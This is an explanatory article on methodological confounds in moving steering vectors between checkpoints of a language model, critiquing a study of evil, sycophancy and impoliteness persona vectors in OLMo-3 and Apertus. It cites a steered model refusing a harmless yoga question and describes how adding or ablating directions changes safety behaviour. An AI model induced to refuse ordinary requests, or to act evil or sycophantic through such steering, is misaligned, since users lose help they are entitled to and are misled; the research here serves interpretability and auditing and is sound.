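# Confounds in moving activation vectors between checkpoints of a language model

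## Steering vectors, checkpoints and what a transfer test measures

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Researchers can record and change these activations while the model runs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations on a question about the health benefits of yoga, the model refused to answer and warned that yoga could be dangerous. A vector that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour is called a steering vector.

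A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. In a transfer test, a researcher takes a steering vector from one checkpoint (the source), adds it to the activations of another checkpoint of the same model (the target), and checks whether it changes the target's behaviour in the same way. If it does, researchers usually conclude that the mechanism behind the behaviour existed at both points in training. This matters to auditors who examine a model before its safety training and want to know whether their findings hold for the version the public uses. But the result also depends on the size of the target's activations, the layer where the vector is added and the format of the prompt, and any of these can cause a false positive or a false negative.

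### The residual stream and the stages of training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, its embedding, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it through a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in:

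h_mid = h + Attn(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Its length at a given layer and token, ‖h‖, is the activation norm. Because layers keep adding to the stream, the norm tends to grow with depth, as *Angular Steering* (2025) notes.

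Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, continues with a preference method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning. A post-trained model is trained to take input in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of text and special tokens that marks where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. A base model has had no such training and continues whatever text it gets.

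### Why coordinates carry over within one training run

A steering vector is a list of coordinates, so it is useful in a second model only if the coordinates mean the same thing there. The architecture does not guarantee this. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. *ARO* (2026) gives the exact rule for transformers with the normalisation step that most current models use. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that this step causes no trouble because it divides an activation by its length, which rotation does not change.

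Two runs that start from different random weights can therefore end up computing much the same thing in unrelated coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million parameters, and fitted the rotation that best aligned the activations of one copy with those of another. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Steering vectors moved between copies without the rotation shifted the recipient's output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as far as they shifted the source's. McCann classes this as inverted transfer, but it would have counted as a success in a test that measured only whether the output changed.

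Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some individual coordinates in trained models do have special significance, so the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate's updates separately.

Vectors should transfer much better between checkpoints of a single run than between separate runs, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves the model's predictions and training error unchanged, so plain gradient descent does not push the weights towards such a rotation. There is little evidence on how far the coordinates drift in practice. McCann fitted a dictionary of features to the activations of one checkpoint and applied it to another from the same run. In a two-layer toy model, between steps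 30,000 and 58,000, the dictionary still accounted for 90 to 95 per cent of the variance. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run, it did worse than guessing the average activation every time, and recovered to 73 per cent only after a fitted rotation. The size of that rotation implies a cosine of about 0.72 between a typical direction and its rotated image, where 1 would mean no movement. Between separate runs, the cosine is practically zero. As McCann says, the Pythia result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer of a very small model. It still suggests that a shared run makes coordinates similar, and that very early checkpoints deserve less trust.

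### Adding, ablating and reading a direction

The usual recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. A researcher collects activations at one layer and one token position for examples that show a trait and for examples that do not, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a vector at every layer for each template token after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. They note that the vector's direction is the line along which the average activations for the two sets differ, and its length is the distance between those averages.

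The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90 per cent of a dataset from one cluster of topics. A vector built from class averages then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46 per cent. If such a vector works in another checkpoint, part of what transferred may be the topic.

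Researchers put these directions to three uses. Addition pushes the activation along v, with a coefficient α that sets the strength and sign:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction. With u = v/‖v‖, the same direction at length 1,

h′ = h − (u·h)u

A probe is a linear classifier that leaves the activations unchanged. It computes a score, w·h + b, and classifies the trait as present if the score is above zero. The weights w can be the difference of means or come from a separate fit.

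Only addition depends on the length of v. Doubling v doubles the change to the activation, unless the researcher halves α. Ablation uses only the direction u, and the amount it removes depends on the target's own activation. Doubling both w and b leaves a probe's classifications unchanged. The scale of the target's activations still matters for a probe, because a threshold b fitted on activations of norm 20 may be wrong for activations of norm 100.

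Addition, ablation and probing also test different things. A successful addition shows that pushing activations along the direction is enough to cause the behaviour. A successful ablation shows that the behaviour depended on something along that direction. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can find the information in the activations, and the model may not use it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the neurons most selective for a concept were good indicators of it, but forcing one of them on degraded the output without introducing the concept. A direction spread across the whole activation did steer the model.

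### RMSNorm and relative strength

Attention and MLP blocks do not work on the residual stream directly. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, among others, the activation first passes through RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = h / (‖h‖/√d)

where d is the number of coordinates. Whatever the length of h, the result has length √d. A learned gain then stretches each coordinate by a fixed factor. The block that follows thus receives the direction of the activation and no information about its length. As *Angular Steering* observes, adding a vector to the stream amounts, from the point of view of the next block, to turning the activation towards that vector.

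The size of the turn depends on proportions. Take a positive coefficient, and define relative strength η as the length of the added vector divided by the target's activation norm at that place, η = α‖v‖/‖h‖. Let c be the cosine between h and v before steering. After addition and normalisation, the component along v is

√d × (c + η) / √(1 + 2cη + η²)

The norm ‖h‖ no longer appears on its own. If two checkpoints have the same starting angle and the same relative strength, the next block receives the same amount of the steering direction in both, no matter how much their activations differ in size.

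Suppose the added vector has length 10 and is at right angles to the activation, so that c = 0 and the activation turns by arctan(10/‖h‖). With an activation norm of 20, the relative strength is 0.5, the activation turns by about 27 degrees, and the normalised component along v is 0.45√d. With a norm of 100, the relative strength is 0.1, the turn is about 6 degrees, and the component is 0.10√d. The same vector now produces a turn and a component between four and five times smaller. The researcher would need a vector of length 50 to restore the 27-degree turn.

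Norms do differ on this scale between layers and model families, and they can change substantially during pretraining. Raw coefficients can contribute to a false trend across model sizes, as Wu and colleagues found when they steered five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. With an unscaled vector and a fixed coefficient, the effect rose steadily with model size, which could be mistaken for an ability that larger models acquire. But the vector's length as a fraction of the activation norm ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the models, with no clear relation to size. Once they scaled the vector to each model's norm and chose layer and strength on held-out concepts, no significant trend remained, though the confidence interval does not rule out a moderate one. The false trend depended on the combination of an unscaled vector, a particular outcome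 measure, and a fixed layer and strength, and correcting any one of these removed it.

An activation's length still matters after its angle is controlled. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone, in seven models and for four concept datasets. The scaled activations did about as well as the raw ones, and the norm alone did little better than chance, so these concepts are encoded in direction. Yet when they steered hard towards a concept, letting the norm rise by 20 per cent gave more fluent text than holding it fixed, with little change in how strongly the concept was expressed. One plausible reason is that later blocks add outputs of their own size to the altered activation in the residual stream, and these outputs change a longer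 activation proportionally less.

Researchers also differ in which norm they divide by. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses the average norm over a set of unsteered activations at the layer, while Xenos and colleagues use the norm of each token as they steer it. The two methods give nearly the same result when tokens have similar norms, but can differ greatly when the text contains an outlier token, often the first, whose norm is many times larger than the rest. A transfer test must use the target's norm, because a coefficient tuned on the source depends on the source's scale.

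### From "the vector still works" to "the mechanism persisted"

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy from early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B and found that these vectors still steered the fully post-trained version. They concluded that post-training keeps a direction formed during pretraining rather than creating a new one.

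Even with a flawless set-up, adding a vector tests only whether the target's later layers still respond to that direction, not whether its earlier layers still write anything along it without intervention. Post-training could in principle stop a model from producing a signal while leaving intact the mechanisms that would respond to it. Ablation comes closer to testing whether the target produces the signal, since removing the component along that direction can only matter if the target was producing it.

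The size of steering vectors is also a reason to doubt that they recreate a natural state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vectors that worked were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models' activations. Although one of the two models responded selectively to the right vector, the paper does not conclude that steering had recreated such a state.

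Mistakes in the test's set-up can also produce an apparent transfer (a false transfer) or hide a real one (a false failure). The following examples are invented, but each requires only an ordinary oversight.

A difference in activation norm between checkpoints can produce both false failures and false transfers. For example, a researcher takes a politeness vector of length 10 from an early checkpoint with activation norm 20 and adds it unchanged to a late checkpoint with norm 100. It has no effect, and the researcher reports that training overwrote the direction. The vector would have worked at length 50, so this is a false failure. A false transfer can occur if the researcher instead moves a rudeness vector of length 40 from the late checkpoint to the early one. The vector is then twice as long as the activation, which turns by about 63 degrees, and the model produces curt, broken fragments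 that an automated judge marks as rude, though any vector of that length might have done the same.

The choice of layer can cause both false negatives and false positives. Suppose a direction steers the source best at layer 12, but post-training has shifted the relevant computation so that the target responds only at layer 16. Testing only layer 12 would give a false negative. Searching every layer of the target avoids this but can produce a false positive. At layer 30 of 32, little computation is left, so a refusal vector inserted there may only raise the probability of the word "sorry". If the scoring counts apologies as refusals, the search will select layer 30 and the test will count this as a transfer, even though the target never classified the request as one to refuse.

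The chat template can cause both false failures and false transfers. In one case, a researcher extracts a vector from a base model on plain text, then adds it to the post-trained model at the last word of the user's question. The post-trained model forms its response at the template tokens after the question, where the vector is absent, so the test gives a false failure. A false transfer can occur when a researcher moves a refusal vector from the post-trained model to the base model. The researcher runs the steered prompts in the chat template but takes the unsteered baseline from an older run on plain text. The template alone makes the base model write more like an assistant, refusals included, and the researcher wrongly attributes the refusals to the vector.

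### The standard controls

The natural comparison for a transferred vector is a native vector, one extracted from the target itself. If the native vector also fails, the transferred vector's failure isn't evidence about persistence, because the target may resist any steering at that layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a scale on which the unsteered target scores 0 and the target steered with its own vector scores 1. Its vectors are trained to improve reasoning rather than computed as a difference of means, but the scoring would work for either kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from the base model scored 0.74 in the instruct model, while vectors from the instruct model scored only 0.28 in the base model. The corresponding scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models were 0.55 and 0.36. Testing in only one direction would have missed this asymmetry. Tan, Chanin and colleagues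 (2024) use a similar ratio in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* to compare vectors across prompt settings. Any such ratio becomes unstable when the native effect is close to zero, so the raw effects should be reported with it.

Comparing the steering vector with a random vector of equal length tests whether the effect depends on direction or whether any disturbance of that size would produce it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) follows a typical procedure, drawing five vectors from a Gaussian distribution, scaling each to the length of the steering vector, and using the same five in every condition. This control is necessary but rather easy to pass, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, so it mostly changes the activation in ways that have little effect on the model.

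*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a model carry out a particular task. Its results for a Qwen model and a Llama model would both have passed a test that used only a random vector as a control. In the Qwen model, the correct vector had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector of equal length, but three structured comparison directions of equal length scored between 0.61 and 0.67. In the Llama model, the correct vector scored 0.82 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09.

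Shuffling the labels gives a stricter test than using a random vector. The researcher keeps the same activations, reassigns the labels "trait" and "no trait" at random, and computes the difference of means again. This vector has no systematic connection with the trait, but it lies in the part of the space where real activations vary. It is usually shorter than the true vector, because random groups have similar averages, so it too must be scaled to equal length. Raj compared steering vectors with random and shuffled vectors in four instruction-tuned models. The comparison also included control directions matched for how much they disturb unrelated outputs, an idea from *SteerCheck* (2026). The real vectors did substantially better than all three kinds of control.

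Finally, a sweep of coefficients shows how the effect changes with steering strength. Tan and colleagues steer at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a line to the model's preference for the target answer and use the slope to measure steerability. A line summarizes the effect well only over a limited range. When Wu and colleagues raised the relative strength, the effect rose, peaked at low to intermediate values and then fell as the output degraded. A single strength may therefore be near the peak for the source checkpoint but below or above it for the target, so comparing the two at that strength means little. The sweep should also cover layers, because all the models in that comparison steered best at about 0.8 of their depth, and a conventional choice of two thirds gave erratic results.

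Researchers who sweep over layers and strengths may be tempted to report only the best result. To avoid this, Raj chooses the layer and strength on one set of data, freezes them, and tests on another, with a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose on general benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings passed both the behavioural and the benchmark test on new data; with three points, 72.7 per cent did. Averages can also hide differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues found that for some behaviours the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way, and that part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B.

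If the prompts match and the target's native vector works, but the transferred one fails at every layer and strength, scale is not a good explanation for the failure. The direction may be gone from the target, or it may have moved to other coordinates. If it has moved, an affine map fitted from the source's activations to the target's may recover it.

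## Persona vectors in OLMo-3 and the growth of activation norms

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished OLMo-3 model. Their steering formula corrects for activation norms, and they published the layer, coefficient and effect for most of their tests, so readers can check how much the correction achieves. The correction removes the crudest confound, the difference in scale between checkpoints. It leaves differences in steering strength between some of the models, and it cannot correct for the large angle between early and late vectors.

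### Extraction and the steering formula

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. They sampled 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, the first after 4.2 billion tokens of text and the last after 6.1 trillion. They then applied the vectors to the final base model and to the versions produced by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, the last of which is the released Instruct model.

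Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them text to continue. One prompt described a man called Alex who wants to cause harm, then began a sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A matching prompt described a kind Alex. The extraction set for each trait had five such pairs of descriptions and 20 situations. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that were incoherent or did not show the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of character, taken over the generated tokens of the remaining continuations.

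The filter limits how early in pretraining vectors can be extracted. At 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, the model could not produce enough usable text for any of the traits. The first vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness come from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of pretraining, and the first for humour from the one at 21 billion. The directions may have existed before they could be extracted.

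The steering formula is

h′ = h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here v/‖v‖ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, μ is the target's average activation norm at the chosen layer, and c is a coefficient. Dividing by ‖v‖ removes the source's scale, and multiplying by μ introduces the target's scale, so c is close to the relative strength η defined earlier.

The researchers measured the effect of steering on 20 new neutral prompts per trait, sampling ten continuations of each. They subtracted the unsteered model's average trait score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the steered model's. Base models continued plain text while post-trained models answered in their chat template, so the prompt format changed along with the target.

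### Results in the post-trained models

The table shows the effects of three vectors for each trait in OLMo-3 Instruct: the earliest vector, the vector from the final base model, and the native vector from Instruct.

| Trait | Earliest vector | Final base vector | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +0.09 | +11.30 | +19.36 |
| Sycophancy | +4.71 | +7.11 | +20.14 |
| Impoliteness | +0.79 | +9.61 | +20.60 |
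| Humour | +0.20 | +1.15 | +8.59 |

The vectors from the final base model had a statistically significant effect for all four traits. The effect was 58 per cent of the native vector's for evil, 35 per cent for sycophancy and 13 per cent for humour. The effects for impoliteness can't be compared this way, because the transferred and native vectors went into different layers at different strengths. These results are good evidence that Instruct still responds to directions that existed at the end of pretraining.

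The evidence for the earliest vectors is much weaker. The effect for evil is statistically significant but only +0.09 points on a 100-point scale, and a change that small can pass the test if it recurs across prompts. For impoliteness, none of the eleven sources up to 1.25 trillion tokens had a significant effect on Instruct. The first that did was at 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. Humour vectors had almost no effect before the same point. Only sycophancy supports the claim that a vector from the first 0.2 per cent of pretraining still noticeably steers the released model.

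Yet the early vectors worked in the checkpoints they came from. At 12.6 billion tokens, the native effects were +9.69 for evil, +12.14 for sycophancy and +16.94 for impoliteness. Something that changed between that checkpoint and Instruct made two of these vectors nearly useless in Instruct.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared the post-training stages and concluded that most of the suppression of these traits happens during DPO. The evil vector from the final base model scored +24.04 after SFT, +12.62 after DPO and +11.30 in Instruct. The impoliteness vector's score fell similarly, from +20.01 to +10.30 to +9.61. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because all three targets received the same vector at the same layer and coefficient, with μ measured separately in each. A difference in average norm is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop.

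The paper's claim that SFT suppresses impoliteness is less secure. It rests on native vectors, whose effect dropped from +38.09 in the final base model to +2.52 after SFT. But the impoliteness vector from the final base model raised the same SFT model's score by 20 points, and one from slightly earlier in pretraining raised it by 36. The transferred vectors were applied at layer 20 with a coefficient of 0.75, and the native one at layer 16 with 0.5. The SFT model could evidently still be steered towards impoliteness, so the small native effect may come from a poor vector, the wrong layer or too small a coefficient rather than from suppression of the trait.

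Individual figures are also noisy. The native effect for sycophancy was +7 at 210 billion tokens, +42 at 415 billion, +22 at 1.25 trillion and +14 at 3 trillion. With only 20 prompts per trait, a difference of a few points between two checkpoints means little.

As controls, the researchers used three random directions and three vectors built from shuffled labels, all scaled to the same length as the real vector. On the five checkpoints tested, the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large as the controls. Steering at these strengths does make the text less coherent. In a separate test on the final base model, evil steering lowered average coherence to about 59 out of 100. But the random vectors never raised the evil score, so the judge was not simply scoring incoherent text as evil. The controls cover vectors that steer their own checkpoint, but not transfers to post-trained models,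 where many of the effects are much smaller and a matched control would be more useful.

The replication used Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, and 15 checkpoints from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens. Vectors from its final base model raised sycophancy in Apertus Instruct by 30 points, impoliteness by 29 and evil by 5. Early vectors were again weaker. For impoliteness, every source checkpoint up to 2.1 trillion tokens scored below 10, and every later one scored above 23. The sycophancy vector from 210 billion tokens raised the final base model's score by 16 points with c = 0.2, but had no significant effect on Instruct even with c = 0.5. That failure must have a cause other than weak steering, such as changes from post-training or the switch to a chat template.

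### Why activation norms drift

The correction matters because activation norms change during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted the average norms in OLMo-3 and found that they vary widely, especially at early checkpoints. This seems odd at first, because if normalisation removes the length of an activation before the next block, it is not obvious why training would change that length.

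Normalisation leaves the length free to drift. Suppose a model normalises both the input to every block and the final activation used to predict the next token. Doubling the embedding and the output of every block makes the residual stream twice as long everywhere, but each block still receives the same normalised input, and the predictions do not change. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) call this a normalisation symmetry in *Learnable Multipliers*. Because the training error is the same at every scale, minimising it does not push the activations back to a smaller one.

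Random noise tends to increase the scale of the weights. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of text, so part of every update is noise. In a space with very many dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to the current weight vector, so it makes the vector longer. If the vector has length 10 and the step has length 1, the new length is √101, or about 10.05. After 100 such steps in unrelated directions, it is √200, or about 14.1.

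Weight decay opposes this growth by shrinking the weights by a small fraction at every step. Velikanov and colleagues describe the balance between the two as an equilibrium in which the size of a weight matrix is proportional to

√(learning rate / weight decay)

The size of the weights then depends largely on two settings the developers chose, and only slightly on the data. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would halve the equilibrium size, though the weights would take time to reach it. Since developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, checkpoints from the same run can differ in scale for this reason alone.

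To free the matrices from this equilibrium, Velikanov and colleagues gave them learnable multipliers without weight decay. The blocks' outputs to the residual stream then grew throughout training. A very light weight decay on the multipliers suppressed this growth. In a model without such multipliers, the equilibrium of the weight matrices limits this kind of drift but does not keep the activations at a constant size.

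McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, directly tested how weight decay affects activation size. They took a 51-million-parameter model whose activations were near their largest and continued training it under several settings. Without weight decay, the typical size of an activation coordinate kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent when the learning rate also declined. In a separate series of runs, the peak size of the largest coordinate was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak.

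Activation norms can rise and later fall within one training run, and researchers cannot safely infer them from the weights. At the standard setting, McClendon and colleagues found that the largest activation coordinate shrank after its peak while the norm of the weights that produce it kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5. They did not establish why. A researcher who wants to rescale a steering vector therefore has to measure the activations of each checkpoint.

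Length does have one effect during training. The gradient that flows back through a normalisation step is inversely proportional to the activation's length, so longer activations pass back a weaker training signal. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient rose as the overall length fell, and the product of the two stayed nearly constant.

These results come mostly from small models that normalise the input to each block, and McClendon and colleagues measured mainly the token that receives the most attention from other tokens. The results explain how norms can drift, but we cannot infer from them how far the norms moved in OLMo-3.

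Training may also produce some of the growth in norm with depth. When Velikanov and colleagues let models learn their own scales, later blocks produced relatively larger outputs. A researcher who moves an insertion point from layer 16 to layer 20 therefore needs a new value of μ, even in the same checkpoint.

### How an unscaled vector creates a trend

Suppose four checkpoints represent a trait in the same direction and respond to it in the same way. They differ only in activation norm, which doubles from each checkpoint to the next, starting at 10 and ending at 80. Suppose also that the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, and that the trait score rises by 40 times the share of the normalised activation that lies along the vector. These numbers are invented because the OLMo-3 norms are available only as a plot.

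| Checkpoint | Activation norm | One vector of length 10, added to each checkpoint | Each checkpoint's own vector, added to checkpoint 4 | Either test with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +28 | +2 | +18 |
| 2 | 20 | +18 | +4 | +18 |
| 3 | 40 | +10 | +8 | +18 |
| 4 | 80 | +5 | +15 | +18 |

In the third column, the researcher adds the same vector to every checkpoint without rescaling it. The effect falls from 28 points to 5, as if training had gradually erased the trait. In the fourth column, the researcher takes a vector from each checkpoint and adds it to the last checkpoint. These vectors have lengths of 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the difference between two average activations grows with the activations themselves. The effect rises from 2 points to 15, as if the trait had gradually formed. The trait did not change in either case, and with the formula used for OLMo-3, the effect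 is the same in every row.

The false trend in the fourth column has the same shape as the real result for evil, which rose from +0.09 to +11.30 as the source checkpoint came from later in training. The researchers scaled every vector to the same length before adding it to Instruct, so this rise must come from the directions of the vectors. If they had added raw vectors, growing norms could have produced much of it.

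### Differences in strength that remain

The formula makes c a relative strength only if μ is close to the norm of the activations that the researchers steer. They measured μ at the last prompt token but added the vector only to response tokens. If response tokens have norms 25 per cent higher than that of the last prompt token, a coefficient of 0.5 gives a true relative strength of 0.4.

Using the last prompt token avoids averaging over the whole prompt, which could include an outlier token with an enormous norm. But Aparin and Gaintseva found that the last prompt token can be a poor guide to the response, particularly in a base model. They measured the spread of activation norms, as a percentage of the average norm, three quarters of the way through several models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the spread was 8.8 per cent at the last prompt token and 89.6 per cent over generated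 tokens. In the instruct version, the figures were 8.0 and 12.5 per cent.

If OLMo-3 behaves similarly, a single value of μ suits Instruct much better than the base checkpoints. With μ = 40 and c = 0.5, every token receives a vector of length 20. This turns a response token with norm 40 by 27 degrees, as intended, but turns a token with norm 20 by 45 degrees and one with norm 80 by only 14. In a base model, the vector's length might therefore be right on average but far too large or too small for many individual tokens.

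This error matters less when the target model stays the same. The mismatch between prompt and response was the same for every vector added to Instruct, so it cannot easily explain why late vectors worked better than early ones. It could distort a comparison between a base model and Instruct, because the mismatch may differ between the two.

The researchers retuned the coefficients for the post-trained models, which is a larger problem for comparisons between targets. They chose each coefficient to keep the text coherent. This is reasonable for testing whether a vector works at all, but it means they steered different targets at different strengths.

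| Model and trait | Base checkpoints with their own vectors | Post-trained model with base vectors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, evil | layer 16, c = 0.5 | layer 16, c = 0.55 |
| OLMo-3, sycophancy | layer 16, c = 0.5 | layer 16, c = 0.5 |
| OLMo-3, impoliteness | layer 16, c = 0.5 | layer 20, c = 0.75 |
| OLMo-3, humour | layer 20, c = 0.3 | layer 20, c = 0.3 |
| Apertus, evil | layer 16, c = 0.2, later 0.5 | layer 16, c = 0.6, later 0.4 and 0.3 |
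| Apertus, sycophancy | layer 16, c = 0.2 | layer 16, c = 0.5 |
| Apertus, impoliteness | layer 20, c = 0.15 | layer 20, c = 0.7 |

The largest change is for impoliteness in Apertus. The vector from the final base model raised that model's own score by about 22 to 24 points in two runs, and it raised the score of Instruct by 29. But the coefficient was 0.15 in the base model and 0.7 in Instruct, which is nearly five times as large. An activation at right angles to the vector would turn by 8.5 degrees with the first coefficient and 35 degrees with the second. Comparing only the effects would miss this difference and wrongly suggest that post-training had left the model as easy to steer as before.

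In Apertus, the coefficient for evil also changed with the source. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list a single value of 0.3 in their summary of the settings for Instruct, but their full results give 0.6 for the six earliest sources, 0.4 for the next two and 0.3 for the rest. The largest effect, +9.15, came from the second-earliest source at a coefficient of 0.6, while the final base vector produced +4.52 at 0.3. Because earlier sources had larger coefficients, these results cannot show whether evil vectors improved during pretraining. The summary also omits the change of layer and coefficient for impoliteness in OLMo-3, which appears only in the full results.

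Other comparisons still hold. The coefficients for sycophancy are the same in OLMo-3 Instruct and Apertus Instruct, and those for impoliteness are close. Stronger steering therefore does not explain why the effects in Apertus were three to four times as large, and the researchers' suggestion that Apertus Instruct may be easier to steer is plausible.

### Early vectors and the effective dose

Two vectors of the same length can push different distances along the direction that matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared each checkpoint's vector with the one from the final base model. At the earliest usable checkpoint, the cosine between them was about 0.3, or an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine rose steadily during pretraining, with the largest changes near the start.

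In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 indicates a strong relation between two directions. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

This baseline is too easy to beat because real activations do not vary equally in all directions. Two unrelated persona vectors from the same model may well have a cosine above 0.016. The researchers also noticed that the vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during pretraining, so an early evil vector might resemble the final one only because both encode a generally hostile tone. Comparing the early evil vector with the final impoliteness vector, and with vectors built from shuffled labels, would show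 how much of the 0.3 cosine is specific to evil.

If an early vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.3 with the final vector, it has a component of 0.3 along the final direction and 0.95 at right angles to it. With the coefficient of 0.55 used for evil in Instruct, the early vector pushes the activation by 0.165 of the activation's norm along the final direction and by 0.52 at right angles to it. The final vector pushes it by the full 0.55 along the final direction. If only that direction affects behaviour, the effective dose of the early vector is the coefficient times the cosine, which is less than a third of the coefficient.

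Raising the coefficient does not fully solve this. If an activation is at right angles to both vectors, adding the final vector and normalising gives it a component of 0.48√d along the final direction, while adding the early vector gives 0.14√d. Raising the early vector's coefficient from 0.55 to 1.83 to compensate for the cosine would increase that component only to 0.26√d, because the part of the early vector at right angles to the final direction grows too and takes up most of the activation. No coefficient can raise the component above 0.30√d, and the text would probably become incoherent long before that point.

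If effects were proportional to the effective dose, the earliest vectors would have about 30 per cent of the effect of the final ones. In Instruct, they had 66 per cent of the effect for sycophancy and less than 1 per cent for evil. Geometry may explain part of the difference, since sycophancy was the only trait whose vector stayed close to where it began on a two-dimensional map of all the vectors. The response may also have a threshold. A model that has learned to avoid harmful answers might respond to the evil vector only when the dose is large enough.

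Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from the final base model using short dialogues and short stories in place of descriptions of Alex. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector steered the model in every format, with at most one marginal exception. On dialogue prompts, the vector from stories raised the evil score by 25.5 points and the vector from dialogues by only 18.8. Several quite different directions can therefore produce text that a judge scores as evil, so the part of an early vector that lies outside the final direction may contribute to its steering effect.

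Some of the angle between vectors from different checkpoints may be measurement noise, because early checkpoints produced fewer continuations that passed the filter, and an average over fewer examples is noisier. A researcher could estimate this noise by splitting one checkpoint's examples in half, computing a vector from each half, and taking the cosine between the two. If the cosine is close to 1, the direction did move during pretraining.

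A second test would check whether the early vector acts as a weak dose of the final one or through a different mechanism. The researcher would steer Instruct with the final base vector at a coefficient of 0.165, the effective dose of the early vector at 0.55. Similar effects would suggest that the early vector works through the part it shares with the final one. If the early vector worked better, its other components would also be contributing to the effect, and if it worked worse, they would be interfering with it.

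### Three ways to set the strength

Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the same vector to every response token, scaled to the target's average norm. Xenos and colleagues scale it to each token separately:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

With α = 0.5, tokens with norms of 20 and 80 both turn by 27 degrees if they start at right angles to the vector. The formula removes the mismatch between prompt and response because it uses the norm of the token it changes. In a base model whose response norms vary as widely as those of Llama 3.1 8B, it should steer tokens much more evenly than a single average norm would. It also adds a very large vector to tokens with unusually large norms, so researchers may need to exclude those tokens.

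Scaling to each token fixes the relative strength but not the final angle, which also depends on where the activation started. Aparin and Gaintseva set the angle directly. They choose the cosine γ that the activation should have with the steering direction, and compute the length of the vector that each token needs:

length = ‖h‖ × (γ√(1 − k²)/√(1 − γ²) − k)

where k is the token's cosine with the direction before steering. A token that already points towards the trait receives a smaller push.

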